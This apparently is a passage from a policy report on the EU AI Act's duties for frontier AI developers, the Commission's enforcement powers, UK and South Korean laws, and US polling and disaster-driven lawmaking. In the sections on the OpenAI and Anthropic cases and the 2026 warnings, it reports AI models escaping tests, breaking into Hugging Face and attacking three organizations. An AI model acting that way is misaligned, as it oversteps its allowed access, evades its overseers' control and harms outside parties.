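- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

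This is a development mandate, because a developer with weak safeguards could be breaking the law even if it described them honestly. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing rule.

The law also covers more kinds of harm than US frontier bills do, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to CSIS, an incident counts as serious if it causes even one death, rather than 50, or a serious cybersecurity breach.

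### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains how much testing is enough and how soon to report an incident, which Article 55 does not specify. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

| Duty in the Act | What a company that signs the code agrees to do |
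|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Use outside evaluators as well as its own staff, with two exceptions |
| Assess and mitigate risks | Write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents | Report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
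| Provide adequate cybersecurity | Protect the weights against theft by outsiders and by its own staff |

If thieves stole the weights of a model that can hack a power company, a developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the theft. The three US state laws would require a report only if someone was hurt.

Signatories also agree not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, except that the company decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning.

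The duties in the Act are mandatory whether or not a company signs the code. A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to *Article 101*, the European Commission's online edition of the rule on penalties, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

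The requirement for outside evaluation caused the most heated dispute. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, so industry argued that the code added a duty that legislators had not enacted. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or the developer can't find qualified experts. The second exception could weaken the requirement considerably, because few organizations can test a frontier model for the most serious risks.

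### How the duties became law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on December 6, 2022, according to European Sources Online. That was six days after ChatGPT's release. By the time the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, ChatGPT was famous, and members had added duties for developers of the models behind such products.

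The duties nearly failed in the final negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same argument a year later. France and Germany also had developers to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both lobbied against strict rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

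Parliament's negotiators would not accept voluntary rules alone. On December 9, 2023, they and the member governments agreed to put broad duties into the law, apply the heaviest ones only to the most capable models, and leave the details to a code of practice. This gave Parliament duties that the Commission could enforce with fines, while the reluctant governments got flexible wording and a second negotiation, over the code, in which their companies could take part. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May.

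CSIS reports that member governments were reluctant from the start to impose duties on frontier developers. California's SB 1047 went further than EU negotiators ever considered, in its shutdown duty and its rules for companies that supply computing power. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

That comparison is about the kinds of duty in each law. The EU's law covers more models and more risks than SB 1047 would have, and its maximum fines are much larger.

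### The powers in force since August 2026

Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that for the first year, the Commission could not investigate developers, order them to change anything or fine them. It gained those powers on August 2, 2026, and can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

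The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what they were testing.

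The Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it finds an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It could use this power against the model that can hack a power company, but the order would not stop the developer from selling it in the United States.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at only 36 staff, or about two for each model above the threshold. Even with support from a panel of 60 independent scientists, the office would struggle to examine several models closely at once.

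The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In July 2026 it adopted a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives as reasons that technical standards were late and compliance was harder than expected.

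The simplification law did not postpone the duties on frontier developers. One likely reason is that their code of practice was already finished, while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The frontier duties also affect far fewer companies.

The same law added a ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, on companies selling AI systems in the EU that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. This goes further than most US deepfake laws, which apply to the person who publishes the image rather than the company that offers the image generator.

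### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major cases concern models that escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

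The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal question is whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the body of the Act contains a similar exemption. Some lawyers therefore argue that the incidents fall outside the law.

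*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission disagrees and says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development. That wording would have little purpose if the law covered models only after release.

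One way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold developers responsible for the earlier stages of any model they later sell, but keep the exemption for prototypes that never reach customers. The cases might then depend on which models were involved and whether the companies released them. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release.

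The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit described in *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. The companies could reply that they never intended to test their models on other people's systems. OpenAI has another possible defense against a fine, because its agents broke into Hugging Face before the Commission could impose fines.

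Internal use is a related gap. A developer might let its engineers use the power-company model for months before selling it. Apollo Research considers it uncertain how the Act treats general-purpose models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission takes the position in its *General FAQ* that the Act covers some internal uses, such as those essential to a service for outside customers. It's unclear whether using a model to write code for the next one would qualify.

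According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A missed report should be easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, though the research exemption could complicate that case too.

Even if the Commission wins, it will have to choose a useful remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model in question and switched to another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the safety problem.

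### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK's experience suggests that an easy route through the legislature is not enough to get such duties passed. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, then won a large majority in July 2024, which lets a British government pass almost any bill it prioritizes. But ministers have repeatedly delayed this bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration's approach. A dispute over training AI on copyrighted work also made legislation harder. Without a law, the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation to test frontier models.

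South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups it with the EU's AI Act as a law that treats AI as a product. The Korean act combines support for the AI industry with safety rules. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare for safety incidents.

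The Korean duties are broad, but the penalties are very small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so it probably affects few Korean developers. The law is better evidence that a legislature can pass a development mandate than that the mandate will change what companies do.

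### Which conditions helped in Europe

The European Union's duties on frontier developers probably passed mainly because the AI Act was already being negotiated. Parliament could add them to a bill that most governments wanted, so rejecting them meant risking the rest of the law. Negotiators also wanted to finish before the European elections in June 2024. Member governments were reluctant to accept the duties and might never have agreed to consider them in a separate bill. In the US Congress, sponsors of a separate bill on frontier AI have to persuade committee chairs and party leaders to make time for it.

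Leaving the details to a code of practice also helped, because the EU could promise companies a more specific way to comply with the kind of open-ended standard that has mostly failed in US legislatures. The drawbacks were that companies got another chance to weaken the requirements after the law had passed, and that the code came out two months late.

The duties were also easier to pass because Europe had no large frontier developers, so most of the cost would fall on American companies. Newsom, by contrast, governed the state where many of those companies are based. Although Mistral and Aleph Alpha were small compared with OpenAI or Google, their governments came close to removing the binding duties. They might have succeeded if Europe had had a company the size of OpenAI.

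The EU's voting rules made it harder for a few governments to stop the AI Act, and no president or governor could veto it. A law like this generally needs the support of 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47% of the population, enough to keep the others below 65%. But the rules require at least four countries to block a law, so the three would have needed one more.

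The EU also largely avoided the conflict over state law that has divided Congress. The AI Act generally prevents member countries from adding their own restrictions on AI, so companies got a single set of rules for the whole market. Safety groups had little to lose from this, because no member country had a comparable law on frontier models when the negotiations began.

Timing also helped the duties pass. The final talks took place in late 2023, a month after governments met in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety and before the campaign to simplify EU rules. By 2026, the EU was postponing other parts of the same Act. If Parliament had first proposed the frontier duties in 2026, France, Germany and Italy would probably have found it easier to recruit a fourth country to oppose them.

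## Does public concern produce such laws without a disaster?

The European Union imposed duties on frontier developers before any AI disaster, as part of a broader bill. Supporters of similar duties in the United States have had no such bill to add them to, so they have relied more on public opinion. Large majorities of Americans want stricter AI rules, but few choose a candidate because of this issue. Congress has often passed stalled safety bills only after many deaths.

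### What Americans tell pollsters

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of Americans called it important for the country to establish AI guardrails, including 74% who called it very important. The poll reached 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). "Guardrails" could mean anything from parental controls to licensing, so the 91% is weak evidence of support for any particular law. On a question closer to a development mandate, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

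Several other 2026 polls found majority support for regulation, including those from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), Verasight (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026) and Rutgers University (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll by the AP-NORC polling center about the pace of development.

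| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% said too little |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Verasight | July; 1,690 adults | Should independent reviewers check the most powerful systems before release? | 89% in favor |
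| Verasight | Same poll | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% in favor |
| Rutgers University | August | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% to 25% for strict |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27; 1,202 adults | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development? | 86% to 9% in favor |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% said yes |

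Question wording probably explains much of the variation between polls. The Rutgers question gave a reason for each side, and support for strict rules was well below the other polls' figures. The AI Policy Institute's wording favored standards, because it mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users. The institute's other questions are more useful. Voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, which is close to what legislators argue about, and standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.

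Public support for AI safety rules was high before the incidents of 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Republican leaders who resist mandates are therefore not simply following their voters.

The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when comparing the two risks, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. A legislator could respond to the larger group with another law against harmful uses of AI.

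### How many votes depend on it

Political scientists distinguish support for a policy from its salience, which is how much the issue matters to people when they vote. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district, 86% of them want safety standards, and 1% vote mainly on AI. A member who opposes the standards disagrees with 258,000 voters but risks losing at most about 3,000 votes. Those votes might decide a very close race, but most House races are not that close.

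Polls suggest that about 1% of voters consider AI the top issue. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue, and 4% put it first or second. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which polled 1,500 likely voters in May, 1% said AI should be Congress's top priority. According to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said after the election that AI ranked last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes.

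In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI and data centers to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 93% listed inflation. If members of Congress believed their staff, the polls on AI guardrails gave them little reason to act quickly.

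AI looks more important when a poll lets people choose several issues. EconoTimes reports that 35% of adults in an October AP-NORC survey counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, though 85% said the same of the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Mills reports that voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

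These findings are compatible, because an issue can influence many people without being the main reason for their vote. But voting against a data center doesn't imply support for safety audits. Many opponents were worried about electricity bills and water, which a frontier safety law wouldn't address. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters weren't angry about one specific thing but felt the world was "less and less in their control". A candidate could respond to that feeling with almost any AI policy, including a local ban on data center construction.

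Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. The parties' incentives could change, though, because AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

A law can pass even when few voters consider the issue a priority. Illinois passed its audit requirement in a year when hardly anyone chose a candidate based on AI. But when few voters are paying attention, governors, committee chairs and organized groups have more influence, so a bill with 86% support can easily stall.

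### How disasters break a deadlock

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how this kind of deadlock ends. He called the cause a focusing event, meaning a sudden, fairly rare event that affects a particular place or group and either does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials have little chance to manage the news.

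Such an event draws attention to a problem that people had ignored. Groups that had been losing the argument can cite the event as proof that existing policy failed, and opponents find it harder to keep a bill off the agenda. But attention soon fades. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued in the 1980s that reformers therefore need a proposal ready before the opportunity comes.

Three American product-safety laws fit this account to different degrees:

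| Law | Harm | Earlier efforts | Speed once attention arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | More than 100 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide in fall 1937 | Bill stalled for over four years, since June 1933 | About eight months after the deaths |
| Drug amendments, October 1962 | About 10,000 children with birth defects worldwide from thalidomide | Bill pending for 15 months before the story broke, since April 1961 | About three months after the US news reports |
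| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, September 1966 | About 47,000 road deaths in 1965, with no single disaster | House hearings since 1956 | About six months after the bill's introduction |

Elixir Sulfanilamide is the clearest example. A Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it without testing whether it was safe. No law required a test, and federal inspectors could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. After the product killed people, Congress passed a bill that had been stalled since 1933 and added a requirement that companies give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Having a bill ready let Congress act quickly, but the deaths largely explain this requirement, which was the law's strictest.

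The United States mostly avoided the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the sedative without better evidence, so most of the children it injured were in other countries. Officials counted 17 in the United States, where companies had given doctors samples. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, aimed largely at high prices, which a Senate committee had weakened in June 1962. After the Washington Post reported Kelsey's refusal in July, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously. A near-miss can therefore be enough to get a law passed, at least when newspapers can report the harm done elsewhere.

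The car-safety law is the best precedent for acting without a disaster. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965 and blamed car designs for many deaths. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Both chambers then passed the bill without a vote against it. The scandal partly substituted for a disaster, but the bill's supporters could also point to a large and undisputed death toll, and supporters of frontier AI laws have nothing comparable.

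All three of these examples ended in a law, so they make focusing events look more powerful than they are. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks on all gun buyers, and a bipartisan compromise reached the Senate floor within four months. It won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents generally cared more about the issue than supporters did, and they had better organizations. Quinnipiac's 91% might likewise not lead to a law, even after a disaster.

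### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, Americans had several warnings about frontier AI but no catastrophe. The dates show what legislators did around the same time:

| Month | Incident or warning | Bill or law |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos because of its hacking ability | None of the main bills |
| May | | Illinois legislators pass the audit requirement |
| June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days | Great American AI Act draft |
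| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Illinois governor signs the audit law; sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning of human extinction | Senators negotiate a safety bill but publish no text |
| November and December | | SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act |

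The sequence alone doesn't prove that the warnings caused the bills. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025, before any of these events. The sponsors of the 269-page Great American AI Act draft had probably started work before April. Illinois had passed its audit bill before the Hugging Face break-in, and the governor had already promised to sign it.

The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act cited an AI system that had escaped a test the month before and broken into another company's systems (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). They also cited *Pacing the Frontier*, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. Industry leaders rarely warn about their own products like this. But Congress could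 have supported the work the signatories asked for without giving any developer a new duty.

The resignations were also weak focusing events. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's safety culture broken. Both men had inside knowledge of the companies, and public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's warning. But a resignation has no victims, and the two companies could respond with a statement.

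The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition better, because it was sudden and suggested that worse could happen. But its direct victim was a company that most voters had probably never heard of, and nobody was hurt. If the model that can hack a power company blacked out Chicago for a week, millions of people would lose power, and news crews would be filming there the same day.

General opinion of AI hardly moved over the summer. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Feelings may have become stronger, though. Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

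The warnings seem to have prompted the administration to restrict models and negotiate its accord with the companies. In Congress, they have so far led mostly to proposals. Newsweek reported in December that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a pause on advanced AI and Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A bipartisan group of three House members was also starting a caucus on AI safety.

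It is too early to conclude that near-misses can't produce a federal law. The 1938 law came about eight months after the deaths, and by early December less than five months had passed since the end of July, with an election in between. But the thalidomide story led to a law in three months, and neither chamber of Congress had voted on a frontier AI bill after a much longer series of warnings.

### Would a law passed after a disaster be any good?

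A common objection to waiting for a disaster is that frightened legislators write bad laws. They have little time to consult experts, and few want to vote no. After companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, Congress passed a product-safety law in August 2008. Its lead limits also affected old children's books, and its testing rules were expensive for small toymakers. Congress softened the law three years later. After an AI disaster, a similar rush could produce a ban on all open-weight models, including harmless ones.

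The usual reply is that legislators can prepare good drafts in advance, and the December bills could be those drafts. Members could adopt or amend the bills' rules on testing and blocking models instead of writing new ones in a week.

Preparing a bill in advance reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the bill may address a different problem from the one that caused the disaster. The 1962 law made companies prove that their drugs worked, a requirement from Kefauver's earlier bill, although thalidomide's main problem was that it was unsafe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little benefit to patients. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused.

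An AI bill could have the same weakness. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations caused the blackout, Congress might quickly pass a bill that didn't cover that model. Hearings on the December bills would be useful even without a vote, because members could find such gaps before they had to legislate in a hurry.
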